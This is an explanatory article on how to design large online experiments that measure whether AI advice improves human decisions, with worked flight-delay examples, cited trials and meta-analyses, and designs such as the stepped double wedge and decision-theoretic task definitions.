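# Designing large online experiments that measure whether AI assistance changes decision quality

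## What these experiments measure and how they are built

Experiments on AI assistance measure whether people make better decisions when an AI helps them. Researchers give many people the same kind of decision, such as whether a flight will arrive late or which diagnosis fits a patient's symptoms. Some see an AI's answer and others work without it, and the researchers compare how well the two groups decide. Much of this work is medical. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of help from algorithms, 149 of them in medicine. Other researchers recruit members of the public online, which lets a small team collect thousands of decisions within days.

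### Why the AI's own score is not enough

Developers usually test an AI by itself, on questions with known answers, and measure the share it gets right. Wang and Baiocchi point out that this score doesn't show what happens when a person uses the AI as a tool, because the AI's advice affects the result only through the person's decision. The person may ignore good advice or follow bad advice. Often the person already knows the answer, so even perfect advice doesn't change the decision.

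A study of doctors shows how often each of these things can happen. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians answer 16 multiple-choice questions each on skin disease. After each answer the physician saw the choice of an AI system called CORA, together with the sources it cited, and could keep or change the first answer. The published counts sort the 736 decisions like this:

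| Physician's first answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 right, 6 wrong |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 right, 61 wrong |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 right, 17 wrong |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | All wrong |

CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%. The physicians were right 70.8% of the time before they saw its answer and 82.6% afterwards. In nearly two thirds of the decisions, both were right from the start, so the advice could not improve them. The whole improvement came from the 171 decisions in which the physicians were wrong at first and CORA was right. The physicians switched to the correct answer in 110 of these. If they had accepted every correct answer from CORA and rejected every wrong one, they would have been right 94% of the time. The 82.6% could not have been predicted from CORA's accuracy alone, because it also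 depended on whether CORA and the physicians erred on the same questions and on how well the physicians told good advice from bad.

An AI's own score can also mislead someone choosing between two systems. In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) tested two language models on multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with 650 people recruited online. Alone, the stronger model (GPT-4o) beat the weaker one (Llama-3.1-8b) by 25 percentage points on average. When people used the models, the gap shrank to 9 points, or to 5 if they had first tried the question themselves. Chang and colleagues found that people gave the models less complete questions than the test did, which lowered accuracy, but also caught some of the models' mistakes, and the weaker model made more of those.

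Both models are now old, but the problem persists with better ones. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), beginners with access to several leading models outperformed beginners without them on seven of eight sets of biology tasks. But the models working alone often did better than the beginners using them.

### A study with two arms

The physicians' 11.8-point gain may not be due entirely to CORA, because each of them answered every question twice and a second look might have improved some answers anyway. Chanda and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot separate the two effects. The usual remedy is to compare people who have the AI with other people who do not.

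Suppose researchers recruit 400 people and ask each to judge whether 24 past flights arrived late. For every flight, the participant sees the airline, the route, the hour of departure and the weather. Each flight is a case, meaning one item to be decided. Each case has a true answer, which the researchers look up in the airline's records and keep hidden. They have picked the flights so that half arrived late, so someone who guesses blindly will be right about half the time.

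A computer then randomly assigns each participant to one of two groups, called arms, of 200 people each. People in the unaided arm see only the facts about the flight. People in the assisted arm also see the AI's answer, "late" or "on time", which is right for 18 of the 24 flights (75%). Everything else is the same in both arms, including the flights, the instructions and the pay.

The experiment has to assign participants to the two arms at random. If participants could choose, those who found the task hard might pick the AI more often, and the assisted arm would then look worse because of who was in it. Random assignment makes the two arms alike on average in skill, patience and anything else, including traits the researchers did not think to measure. A difference in results larger than chance would produce must then come from the AI's help.

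The outcome is whatever the researchers measure in order to compare the arms, and here it is the share of flights that a participant judges correctly. Each arm makes 200 × 24 = 4,800 decisions. Say that the unaided arm gets 2,880 of them right and the assisted arm 3,216:

- unaided arm: 2,880 / 4,800 = 60%
- assisted arm: 3,216 / 4,800 = 67%
- effect of the AI's help: 67% − 60% = 7 percentage points

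That is about 1.7 more flights right out of 24 for the average participant. In a real comparison of the same form, from *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), 100 people played a board game without an AI and 111 played it with one. Those without the AI finished with an average of 21.52 of the 64 discs and those with it finished with 27.26, so the estimated effect of the help was 5.74 discs.

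The 7-point gain in the flight study is a net figure, the share of decisions the AI's advice corrected minus the share it made wrong. In one breakdown that would produce it, the AI was right and the participant alone would have been wrong in 1,320 of the assisted arm's decisions, and participants took the advice in 528 of these. In another 600 decisions, the AI was wrong and the participant alone would have been right, and participants took the advice in 192. The gain is then 528 − 192 = 336 decisions, or 7% of 4,800. If participants with the same AI instead took the advice in 264 of the decisions where it helped and 300 of those where it hurt, the assisted arm would end slightly below the unaided arm, even though the AI is still right 75% of the time and the average participant alone only 60%.

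Researchers cannot get these inner counts from a plain two-arm study. They have only the two totals, because participants in the assisted arm never record what they would have answered alone. This matters most when the result is close to zero. Wang and Baiocchi warn that a null result sometimes occurs because the advice was delivered in an unhelpful way, and that the same advice might have helped in another form.

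### Accuracy, confidence and calibration

Accuracy is the share of cases decided correctly, whether by a participant, a whole arm or the AI. So far it has been the only measure of a good decision.

Many AI systems also display a confidence, which is a stated probability. In the flight study, the screen might show "70% likely to be late" instead of "late". Participants can state a confidence too, usually on a scale from 0 to 100. It helps to specify which outcome the number refers to, because a 20% chance of being late is also 80% confidence in the answer "on time".

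Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the predicted outcome occurs. To check it, researchers collect all the flights to which the AI gave a 70% chance of being late. If about 140 of 200 such flights arrived late, the AI is well calibrated at that level. The researchers then repeat the check at the other levels. An AI that states 95% confidence in every answer but is right 75% of the time is overconfident by 20 points. In *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) built a card game around a perfectly calibrated AI. Among the hidden cards to which it gave a particular chance of being red, exactly that percentage were red.

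An AI can be well calibrated without being useful. Half of the flights in the invented study were late, so an AI that displayed "50%" for every flight would be perfectly calibrated but would not help anyone tell one flight from another. Accuracy is also an incomplete measure, because two AIs can both be right on 18 of 24 flights while only one gives any sign of which six answers to doubt. Someone who has to decide when to overrule the AI may benefit more from that sign than from a few extra points of accuracy.

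### Where the participants come from

Most researchers do not have 400 people at hand, so they recruit participants through a crowdsourcing platform, a website where people sign up to do short paid tasks. The main one for academic studies is Prolific, a London company founded in 2014. According to Prolific, researchers build the experiment in separate software, link it to the site, and choose who may take part using more than 300 filters, such as age, country and occupation. Eligible people see a short description with the reward and expected time, and decide whether to join. At the end, each participant submits a code, the researcher approves the work, and the platform pays the participant.

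Amazon Mechanical Turk, or MTurk, did the same for all kinds of small online jobs. Kauffman (2026), a former worker on the site, writes in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* that it launched in late 2005, that more than 500,000 workers had once signed up, and that the work typically paid too little. Amazon set its permanent closure for 30 September 2026, but it still comes up constantly in older experiments on AI assistance.

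Online experiments are quick and inexpensive to run. *The Online Laboratory* (2010) repeated several classic laboratory experiments on MTurk, each in under 48 hours and at an average cost of less than a dollar a person, and found broadly the same behaviour as in a laboratory. Prices have risen since, but the advantage remains. If the flight study takes half an hour, 400 people paid £9 an hour, the minimum Prolific recommends, would cost £1,800 before the platform's fee. According to Prolific's advertising page, *Don't let participant recruitment slow your research down*, the platform has over 200,000 active participants and collects all of a study's responses in two hours on average. Large samples are therefore routine. *Choosing and Using Information in Evaluation Decisions* (2025), for example, collected 16,000 evaluations of job candidates from 3,200 people on Prolific in a single month.

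How online data compare with laboratory data depends on the platform. *The Experimenters' Dilemma* (2021) compared the laboratory, Prolific and MTurk using games where private gain conflicts with the good of the group, and estimated that noise made up 14% of the laboratory data and 20% of Prolific's. A small laboratory sample reproduced the standard findings, but the Prolific and MTurk samples did not. In that study, Prolific was still clearly a better choice than MTurk for online research, because its cleaner data more than made up for a price almost 50% higher. A 2024 comparison by Rigotti and colleagues, cited in *Choosing and Using Information in Evaluation Decisions*, found that people on Prolific picked a plainly inferior option no more often than people in a good laboratory, at roughly 11–12%. MTurk later became much worse. In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), the researchers' checks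 flagged 83.7% of MTurk respondents for using a language model, against 8% on Prolific.

Experts are harder to recruit than lay people. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) reviewed 22 studies of how people rely on AI advice and found that 20 of them used lay people or crowd workers, which limits what we can learn from them about the professionals who would use such systems. Screening applicants helps, but few qualify. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) rejected about 90% of applicants to find some 500 competent managers, consultants and data analysts, mostly on Prolific. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) looked for doctors on Prolific and settled for 20 per condition because so few qualified. It also excluded anyone whose first diagnoses were no better than guessing, on the suspicion that they had lied about being doctors.

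Researchers who run experiments online also can't watch their participants. In their remote study, Chanda and colleagues told physicians not to consult colleagues, textbooks or other outside sources, but had no technical means of checking that they complied. Participants can also quit by closing a browser tab, which *The Online Laboratory* identified as a danger whenever the arm a person is in affects the decision to quit. Suppose that 40 people in the unaided arm of the flight study, who would have averaged 45%, get bored and quit. The remaining 160 average almost 64%, and the measured effect of the AI drops from 7 points to just over 3, even though the AI helped the assisted arm just as much.

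A crowd sample is therefore safest when the task needs no training and the researchers want to know how people in general treat advice of a given quality. Predicting whether a flight will be late from the weather and departure time is one such task. An airline giving the same AI to its dispatchers could not assume the same 7 points, because dispatchers know things about flights that the public does not, and a wrong call has worse consequences for them than losing a small bonus.

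## Choosing the comparison and who gets the AI's help when

In the flight study, participants with the AI judged 67% of the flights correctly and participants without it 60%, while the AI alone was right on 75%. The AI helped, but a participant who copied all of its answers would have done better than the average participant who had its help. Researchers therefore have to decide in advance whether to compare people who have the AI's help with people who don't, or with the AI alone. They also have to decide who sees the AI's answer on which cases, because help on one case can change how people decide the next.

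### Better than people alone, or better than both

H, AI and HAI stand for the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and people with the AI. If HAI > H, people do better with the AI than without it, which Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, call human augmentation. A stricter test is HAI > max(H, AI), which requires people with the AI to outperform both people alone and the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues call this synergy, and many other researchers call it complementarity. In the flight study, people with the AI scored 7 points above people alone but 8 points below the AI alone, so the result was augmentation without complementarity. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) treats complementarity as a yes-or-no property, but it helps to report the margin as well, since a team at 74% and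 a team at 61% would both fail the stricter test.

Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis statistically pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The researchers expressed each effect as Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. If scores in the flight study had a standard deviation of 10 points, its 7-point gain would be a g of about 0.7. On average, people with AI beat people alone by 0.64 but fell short of whichever did better alone, people or AI, by 0.23. For decision tasks, in which participants chose from a fixed set of options, the shortfall was 0.27.

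The result depended largely on whether people or the AI did better alone. When the AI did better, people with AI fell short of it by 0.54. When people did better, people with AI beat people alone by 0.46. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments that used the same interface and an AI with the same 73% accuracy on different tasks. People spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which is 4 points below the AI alone. People identifying birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, so the combination beat both. The suggested explanation is that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. Researchers can therefore make complementarity more or less likely by their choice of task.

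Most of the AI systems in that meta-analysis were not generative, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that its studies from 2022–23 showed no overall effect in either direction. A newer synthesis, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covers only generative AI. It used AI agents to find and code the experiments, and by 26 October 2026 it included 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. The same pattern therefore appears with generative AI, but there is much less evidence for the shortfall than the totals suggest, because only 54 of the 451 experiments measured the AI alone, and those may differ from the rest. Smaller experiments also reported larger gains over people alone, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished.

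Few researchers measure the AI's accuracy alone, which is odd because in an online experiment they need only compare the AI's answers with the correct ones, and they already have both. Others leave out a group that works without the AI. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 80 people logic questions from the American law school admission test, with an AI that was right on 60% of them. Participants who also saw the AI's written explanations scored 72.5%, well above the AI. But everyone in that experiment had the AI's answers, so it cannot show whether people with the AI also did better than people alone.

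The choice between the two comparisons depends on who would make the decision if people and the AI did not work together. A firm that could let the AI decide alone should compare people with the AI to the AI alone. Where law, ethics or safety requires a human decision, the useful comparison is with people alone. Vaccaro and colleagues add that a person may be worth keeping even when the AI is more accurate on average, if the person catches rare but very serious mistakes. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and Huang, 2025) provides a statistical framework for comparing people alone, the AI alone and people with the AI. None of these comparisons measures how close participants came to an ideal decision-maker with the same information.

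### Assigning help by participant or by decision

Wang and Baiocchi sorted their 274 trials by how the researchers had assigned the algorithm's help. The researchers randomised participants in 189 trials, individual decisions in 52, and whole groups of decision-makers in 11. In most of the rest, everyone decided first without the algorithm and then with it.

The flight study randomises participants, so comparing its two arms gives the effect of having the AI for the whole series rather than never having it, averaged over the 24 flights. This estimate is noisy because some people are better at the task than others, and it takes large arms to average out those differences.

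Researchers can also get more than two totals from two arms if they record what the AI would have said in the unaided arm, without showing it to participants. In the breakdown of the flight study given earlier, unaided participants would match the AI's hidden answer in 60% of decisions and assisted participants would match its answer in 75%. The AI's help therefore changed 15% of the decisions to match its answer. Dividing the 7-point effect by 0.15 gives an average accuracy gain of about 47 points on those decisions. This fits the underlying counts, in which the AI's help corrected 528 of the 720 changed decisions and made the other 192 wrong. Wang and Baiocchi derive this formula under the condition that nobody rejects an answer because the AI gave it.

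Some researchers reduce noise by having each participant work one block of cases with the AI and another without it, in random order. Of the 189 trials, 65 used this crossover design. Others randomise each decision, so a participant might see the AI's answer for one flight but not for the next. Each participant then serves as their own comparison, so the researchers need fewer people. The median trial that randomised decisions had about 28 participants, compared with about 100 in trials that randomised people.

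Both shortcuts assume there is no carry-over, which occurs when the AI's help on one case affects a participant's decisions on later cases. For example, someone who has just seen the AI make a serious mistake may distrust it on the next flight, and someone who has learned from it that evening flights are often late may use that knowledge on flights where the AI is absent. Raji and Liu argue in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) that most experimenters treat a person's tendency to follow an algorithm as a fixed trait, even though the design of the experiment can change it.

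### Answering first, seeing the AI at once, or asking for it

Researchers still have to decide when participants in the assisted arm see the AI's answer. In a staged reveal, participants answer alone, then see the AI's answer and may revise their own, as the physicians in the CORA study did. This is the most direct way to measure reliance, which is how often a participant takes the AI's answer when it differs from their own.

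Cohen and colleagues gave 27 people up to 16 visual puzzles each, in which they had to find the missing panel of a pattern. Participants answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation of it, and could revise after each step. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after the AI's answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Confidence, on a 1-to-5 scale, barely changed after the AI's answer (3.66 to 3.61) but rose to 3.81 after the explanation. The explanations made people more confident but not more accurate, and comparing only final answers would not have shown this.

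In a staged reveal, everyone goes through the stages in the same order, so part of any gain may come from the second look, as with the physicians. A control group that answers twice and sees nothing new in between would measure that part. A staged reveal may also understate the gain, because people who have committed to an answer may be reluctant to drop it. In a separate experiment, Cohen and colleagues randomly assigned 100 people to work without AI or with one of four kinds of AI support, which was shown from the start. The unaided group got 24.6% right and the supported groups got 53.5% to 60.5%, a gain of 29 to 36 points, compared with 13 in the staged experiment. The two experiments used different selections of puzzles and different mixes of right and wrong advice, so commitment to a first answer may explain only part of the gap.

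*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested whether it matters when people see the AI's assessment. In the experiment, 19 veterinary radiologists checked 40 X-rays of dogs, each for 33 possible findings. A random half saw the AI's assessment at once, and the others recorded a provisional diagnosis first. Those who answered first agreed less with the AI, both when it was right and when it was wrong, and rarely changed their minds. The AI was more accurate than the radiologists, but seeing its assessment at once improved their accuracy only marginally because they also followed its mistakes. The sample was small, and earlier experiments with lay participants had mixed results. Fogliato and colleagues cite one that found a slight improvement from answering first, one that found no difference and one that found less reliance on wrong advice. Researchers should therefore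 use the order that people would meet in practice, and treat a result from one order as evidence about that order only.

In everyday life, people often consult an AI only when they want to. In *Passing the Buck to AI*, Mei, Pang and colleagues (2025) gave 810 volunteers the same choice as they each judged whether ten statements about food were facts or myths. Participants could press a button to see ChatGPT's answer, which was right for six of the statements and wrong for four. They pressed it for 30% of the statements on average. When the AI was right, participants were correct 90% of the time if they had looked at its answer and 84% if they had not. When it was wrong, the figures were 23% and 57%.

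That 34-point drop may not all be harm done by wrong advice, because participants chose when to look at ChatGPT's answer. If they looked mostly when they were unsure, many of their answers would have been wrong anyway. Agreement with the AI is no better as a measure of its influence. Participants gave the same answer as ChatGPT on 83% of the statements where they saw its answer, but also on 67% of those where they never saw it.

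The remedy is to randomise access to the button and compare everyone who had it with everyone who did not, whether or not they pressed it. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, did this with six hard questions about film details, chosen so that the AI's answers were wrong. In one experiment with 843 people, some participants could gain or lose money on each answer and the rest could not. Among those with no money at stake, people with access asked for advice on an average of 5.27 of the six questions. They got 11% right, against 28% for those without access. Because access was assigned at random, offering the AI caused this drop. In another experiment, where the advice appeared automatically, people with the AI and no money at stake got only 7% right. This suggests that unrequested advice reduces accuracy more,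 though the two results come from different samples.

With no money at stake, participants consulted the AI on 88% of the film questions and 30% of the food statements, so the effect of offering help depends heavily on how many people want it. Researchers can influence demand by attaching a penalty to each use. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), researchers randomly assigned people solving logic puzzles to lose 0.1 points per hint, lose 0.18 points per hint, or have no AI. Because the size of the penalty was random, a comparison of the two groups with hints does not depend on who wanted them.

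### Four effects of repeated help

Carry-over is a nuisance, but it is also worth measuring. Anyone who plans to give people an AI for months wants to know whether they use it better or worse over time, and what happens if the AI breaks down. Wang and Baiocchi define four effects that separate these questions.

Take one decision late in the series, say the 20th flight. Let Y(past, now) be the average accuracy on that flight. "Past" is 1 if participants had the AI on all 19 earlier flights and 0 if they never had it, and "now" is 1 if they have it on this flight and 0 if they do not. Suppose that the four possible averages are:

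- never had the AI: Y(0,0) = 62%
- have it now for the first time: Y(0,1) = 70%
- have always had it: Y(1,1) = 66%
- had it until now and have just lost it: Y(1,0) = 59%

| Effect | Formula | On the 20th flight |
|---|---|---|
| Global | Y(1,1) − Y(0,0) | 66 − 62 = +4 points |
| Immediate | Y(0,1) − Y(0,0) | 70 − 62 = +8 points |
| Habituation | Y(1,1) − Y(0,1) | 66 − 70 = −4 points |
| Skilling | Y(1,0) − Y(0,0) | 59 − 62 = −3 points |

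The global effect is the immediate effect plus the habituation effect, here 8 − 4 = 4. An ordinary two-arm study gives only the global effect, so it would miss that the AI helps new users by 8 points and that half of this benefit disappears with use. Someone who saw only the +4 might conclude that the AI is weak. The effect estimates alone don't show why the benefit shrinks. Participants may have started to accept everything the AI says, or they may have grown tired of it and stopped looking. Wang and Baiocchi suggest interviewing participants to find out, then training them further or showing the AI's answer only on the cases where it helps most. If the AI instead did harm at first and users improved later, it would be better to let people practise before they use it on real decisions.

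The same definitions explain why an effect changes between the start and the end of a study. On the first flight nobody has any past experience with the AI, so the global and immediate effects are equal. Suppose both are +10 points, and the global effect falls by 6 points by the 20th flight. Habituation accounts for 4 of those points, and the other 2 come from the immediate effect falling from 10 to 8. This 2-point fall is unrelated to using the AI and may occur because participants have become better at judging flights by themselves, which leaves the AI less to add.

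A negative skilling effect means that people who have used the AI decide worse without it than if they had never had it. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports this kind of harm. One group worked through fraction problems alone with a panel of tips, and another had ChatGPT for only some of the problems. The researchers told the ChatGPT group in advance that it would sometimes be unavailable. Wang and Baiocchi's definitions assume that people do not change their behaviour because they expect to gain or lose help later, so such an announcement can make the result harder to interpret.

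In all 274 trials, at least some participants used the algorithm more than once, but the researchers in only 51 (18.6%) examined whether its effect changed with use or lasted after it was removed.

### Why randomising single decisions gives a biased answer

Suppose a coin toss decides, flight by flight, whether a participant sees the AI. By the 20th flight, the typical participant has had it on about half of the earlier ones. If habituation and skilling grow in proportion to past use, this person is right 68% of the time with the AI, halfway between 70% and 66%, and 60.5% of the time without it, halfway between 62% and 59%. The researchers would report a gain of 7.5 points, although giving people the AI on every flight raises accuracy on the 20th by only 4. Adding participants would not reduce this error, because it comes from the design and not from chance.

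The bias can also go the other way. Wang and Baiocchi model participants who come to follow the AI more and more, whether or not it is right. In a long experiment the bias approaches

−(1 − p)(2μ − 1)β,

where p is the share of decisions with help, μ is the AI's accuracy and β is the extra agreement with the AI that constant use eventually produces. With p = 0.5, μ = 0.75 and β = 0.2, the bias is −0.05, so the study understates the effect by 5 points. The reason is that participants who see the AI half the time develop only half of the 20-point rise in agreement. The missing 10 points of agreement would have brought 5 points of accuracy, because on a yes-or-no question someone who switches to this AI's answer is right 75% of the time instead of 25%. If participants instead grow weary of the AI's mistakes and start to ignore it, the study overstates the effect, provided the AI is better than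 guessing.

### The stepped double wedge design

To measure all four effects, some participants must get the AI late and others must lose it. Wang and Baiocchi propose a stepped double wedge design, which has groups that always have the AI, groups that never do, groups that gain it at each possible point and groups that lose it at each possible point. A series of T decisions needs 2T schedules, so 24 flights would need 48. The researchers in the flight study could make this manageable by switching the AI on or off only between blocks of eight flights. Wang and Baiocchi's formula for group sizes, which keeps the worst possible total error across the four effects as small as it can, would then divide 400 people like this:

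| Schedule | Flights 1–8 | Flights 9–16 | Flights 17–24 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | No AI | No AI | No AI | 90 |
| Always | AI | AI | AI | 75 |
| Gains AI at flight 9 | No AI | AI | AI | 64 |
| Gains AI at flight 17 | No AI | No AI | AI | 73 |
| Loses AI at flight 9 | AI | No AI | No AI | 45 |
| Loses AI at flight 17 | AI | AI | No AI | 53 |

In the last block, comparing the 73 people who have just gained the AI with the 90 who never had it gives the immediate effect. Comparing the 53 who have just lost it with the same 90 gives the skilling effect. The group that never has the AI is the largest because three of the four effects depend on it. As a compromise, the immediate effect now covers the first eight flights with the AI, during which people may already be adapting.

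This design makes the estimates less precise. For the global effect in the last block, the researchers can use only 165 of their 400 participants, and the margin of error is more than 50% wider than with two arms of 200. The estimate of the skilling effect is even less precise. It compares 53 people with 90, at eight flights each, so its standard error, the typical size of a chance fluctuation, is at least 3 points. The experiment could not reliably distinguish a true effect of −3 from chance.

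Wang and Baiocchi used simulations to compare the double wedge's total error, from bias and chance together, with that of randomising single decisions when only the global effect is of interest. When participants came to rely on the AI more and more, the double wedge had the lower total error above about 175 participants if the carry-over was strong (β = 0.2), above about 833 at β = 0.1, and above about 3,678 at β = 0.05. For a study that has few participants and needs only the global effect, they recommend considering two plain arms, which avoid the bias and use every participant.

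A less demanding design can also measure all four effects, but only at a single late point. Researchers give half of the participants the AI for flights 1–16, then randomise everyone again for flights 17–24. This produces the four groups of the worked example, with about 100 people in each, and keeps a plain comparison of 200 against 200 for the first two thirds of the study. Researchers lose only the ability to follow the immediate, habituation and skilling effects from block to block. Both versions assume that the AI stays the same throughout, which is easy to arrange with stored answers and harder with a live chatbot.

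### Whether a long series itself causes overreliance

The median trial in Wang and Baiocchi's review had 28 decisions per participant, and some experiments on AI advice have 50. People who face 50 similar cases in a row may get bored and start clicking whatever the AI suggests, in which case the experiment would be partly causing the overreliance it measures.

In *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?* (2023), Zhang, Tong and colleagues tracked how overreliance changed over a series of cases. They had 47 people read 50 short biographies and choose each person's profession, with an AI's prediction displayed above the text. Each block of five cases contained exactly one wrong prediction. The share of participants who agreed with the wrong prediction started at a little under half and generally rose by about 1.5 percentage points per block, or about 13 points over the ten blocks. Participants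 also spent less and less time on each case.

To test whether tiredness was responsible, Zhang and colleagues had some participants do all 50 cases in one session and the others do them in ten short sessions at least an hour apart. The short sessions brought no clear improvement, and in one analysis the people in them were more overreliant on average. But many found ten sessions annoying, so the split may not have made the work less tiring, and 47 people in four conditions are too few to settle the question. The experiment also had no unaided arm, so it couldn't separate overreliance from the mistakes participants would have made alone, which also become more common when people are tired.

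A group that gains the AI at flight 17 would help to show whether people follow its wrong answers because they are tired or because they have grown used to it. By then, this group will have judged as many flights as people who had the AI from the start, so the two groups should be about equally tired. Each block of eight flights should contain two of the AI's six errors, so that the blocks are comparable. If both groups follow the AI's wrong answers equally often from flight 17 on, experience with the AI is probably not the cause. If the late group follows them less often, growing used to the AI is the more likely cause, and shortening the series would only hide a problem that regular users will have.

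## Choosing a task in which a best decision can be defined

In the biography study, agreeing with the AI's wrong prediction counted as overreliance. But if the AI is usually right and the participant has little else to go on, following its advice is the best choice, even when the advice turns out to be wrong. To judge whether people relied on an AI too much, or decided badly in any other way, researchers need a task in which they can work out the best decision from what the participants knew.

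### The parts of a decision problem

Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025), in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*, take their definition of such a task from statistical decision theory and the economics of information. A decision problem consists of:

- the state, a fact that matters and is uncertain when the participant decides, such as whether a flight will be late
- the signal, which is everything the participant sees about the state, such as the weather, the route and the AI's answer
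- the data-generating model, which gives the probability of each combination of signal and state
- the actions the participant can choose from
- the scoring rule, which gives each action a payoff once the state is known

The data-generating model also fixes the prior, the chance that a flight is late before the participant has seen anything about it. An ideal decision-maker uses Bayes' rule to update the prior with the signal, then picks the action with the highest expected payoff.

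Hullman and colleagues illustrate this with people who decide whether to book a flight. The payoffs, in dollars, could be:

| | Flight on time | Flight late |
|---|---|---|
| Book | +0.50 | −1.00 |
| Decline | −0.50 | +0.80 |

If p is the chance that the flight is late, the expected payoffs are:

- booking: 0.5(1 − p) − p = 0.5 − 1.5p
- declining: −0.5(1 − p) + 0.8p = −0.5 + 1.3p

Booking and declining are worth the same on average when p = 1/2.8, or about 36%, so booking is best only when p is lower. At 40%, booking is worth −$0.10 on average and declining is worth +$0.02, so declining is right even though the flight will probably leave on time. If a participant declines ten such flights, about six will leave on time. A researcher who judged each choice by its outcome would count those six as mistakes, even though the participant made the best decision every time.

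### Where participants lose

An ideal decision-maker goes through four steps, and Hullman and colleagues name a loss for each.

Prior loss comes from starting with the wrong prior. Suppose the AI in the flight study was right on 9 of the 12 late flights and 9 of the 12 punctual ones. When it answers "late", the flight is late 75% of the time. But nobody told the participants that half of the flights were late. Someone who knows how accurate the AI is but assumes that one flight in five is late would put the chance of lateness after a "late" answer at (0.2 × 0.75) / (0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.25), or 43%. They would sensibly answer "on time" against the AI's advice, and the researchers would record this as too little reliance.

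Receiver loss occurs when participants misread the signal, for example by taking "40%" as the chance of being on time. Updating loss occurs when they read it correctly but combine it badly with what they already knew, and arrive at 60% instead of 75%. Optimisation loss occurs when they choose the wrong action given their own beliefs, for example by booking even though they put the chance of a delay at 40%. It also includes slips caused by tiredness or inattention.

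Misunderstanding the task can add to all four losses. For instance, a participant might think that declining a flight never has a downside. Any test for a particular bias therefore also tests whether people understood the instructions.

A study that looks careful can still omit information that participants need to make the best decision. In another invented example from Hullman and colleagues, 500 people each make booking decisions about 20 flights. They start with $10 and lose $0.50 for every mistake. They know that the AI is right 80% of the time, and for each flight they see "the model's confidence in its prediction". One group also sees explanations of the AI's predictions and follows wrong advice more often, so the researchers conclude that explanations cause overreliance. But the participants are never told how often flights are late, or whether the confidence applies to the AI's specific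 answer or to flights of that kind regardless of its answer. They can't work out the chance of a delay, so nobody can say how much they should have relied on the AI. The researchers could fix this by defining the confidence as the chance that the AI's answer is right for that flight, because participants would then not need to know how often flights are late.

### How often studies meet this standard

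Hullman and colleagues checked 46 studies published between 2018 and 2021, sampled from the survey *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (2021). Seven dealt only with matters such as perceived fairness or taste in music. The other 39 drew conclusions about flaws in human decisions. Of these, 10 (26%) gave participants enough information to find the best answer, 7 in every condition and 3 in some conditions. Another 25 did not, and 4 reported too little to tell.

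Only 7 of the 39 studies evaluated decisions by the scoring rule they had given participants. Some studies provided enough information, but it was wrong, usually because researchers told participants how accurate the AI had been on its test data, then showed them cases on which its accuracy was different.

The people who proposed the standard also checked the studies against it. Two of them split the studies and discussed only the difficult ones together, so some classifications are open to dispute. But even if all four unclear studies had met the standard, nearly two thirds of the studies would still have failed it.

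If the researchers assigned the AI's help at random, the difference between the arms still shows whether the help changed accuracy, even when the experiment fails the standard. The 7-point gain in the flight study is therefore still valid. But the researchers cannot conclude that the unaided arm decided badly or that the assisted arm should have followed the AI more.

### The objection that real decisions are vaguer

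Real travellers rarely know how often flights are late or how accurate an app is, so some researchers leave such information out to make the task more realistic. Jessica Hullman gives realism as one of the usual reasons for a loosely defined task, along with the worry that scoring rules confuse people (*In the real world people have goals and beliefs*, 2023).

She answers that people in the real world already have goals and beliefs, which an experiment takes away. A participant paid a small fee to judge someone else's flight cares much less about a delay than a traveller on the way to a wedding. If the researchers supply no goal, participants invent their own, and there is no reason to expect the resulting mix of goals to resemble that of real travellers.

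This is a good answer to the claim that vagueness adds realism, but it doesn't show that every study of judgement needs payoffs. A decision researcher who commented on the post gave two counter-examples. In the first, people rank CVs, and nobody knows the right order. Hullman replied that watching recruiters fill a real vacancy would describe how they behave, but that a laboratory ranking with no stated goal can't be interpreted. In the second, people estimate the chances that the UK would leave the EU, that Greece would, that both would and that at least one would. The first two chances should add up to the same total as the last two, and researchers can check this without paying for accuracy or knowing what will happen. Some standards of good judgement therefore need no scoring rule, but they are weak, because someone's probabilities can be consistent and still badly wrong.

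A drawback of a well-defined task is that participants know the AI's exact accuracy, which most real users do not. The experiment therefore measures how well people use that knowledge once they have it. Researchers can test how much this matters by giving the base rate and the AI's accuracy to only a random half of the assisted arm.

Many participants also bring their own knowledge, which a strict definition of the best decision seems to exclude. Hullman and colleagues suggest recording each person's prediction before they see the AI's, and treating the decision as a choice between the two predictions. The staged reveal described earlier already collects participants' own predictions.

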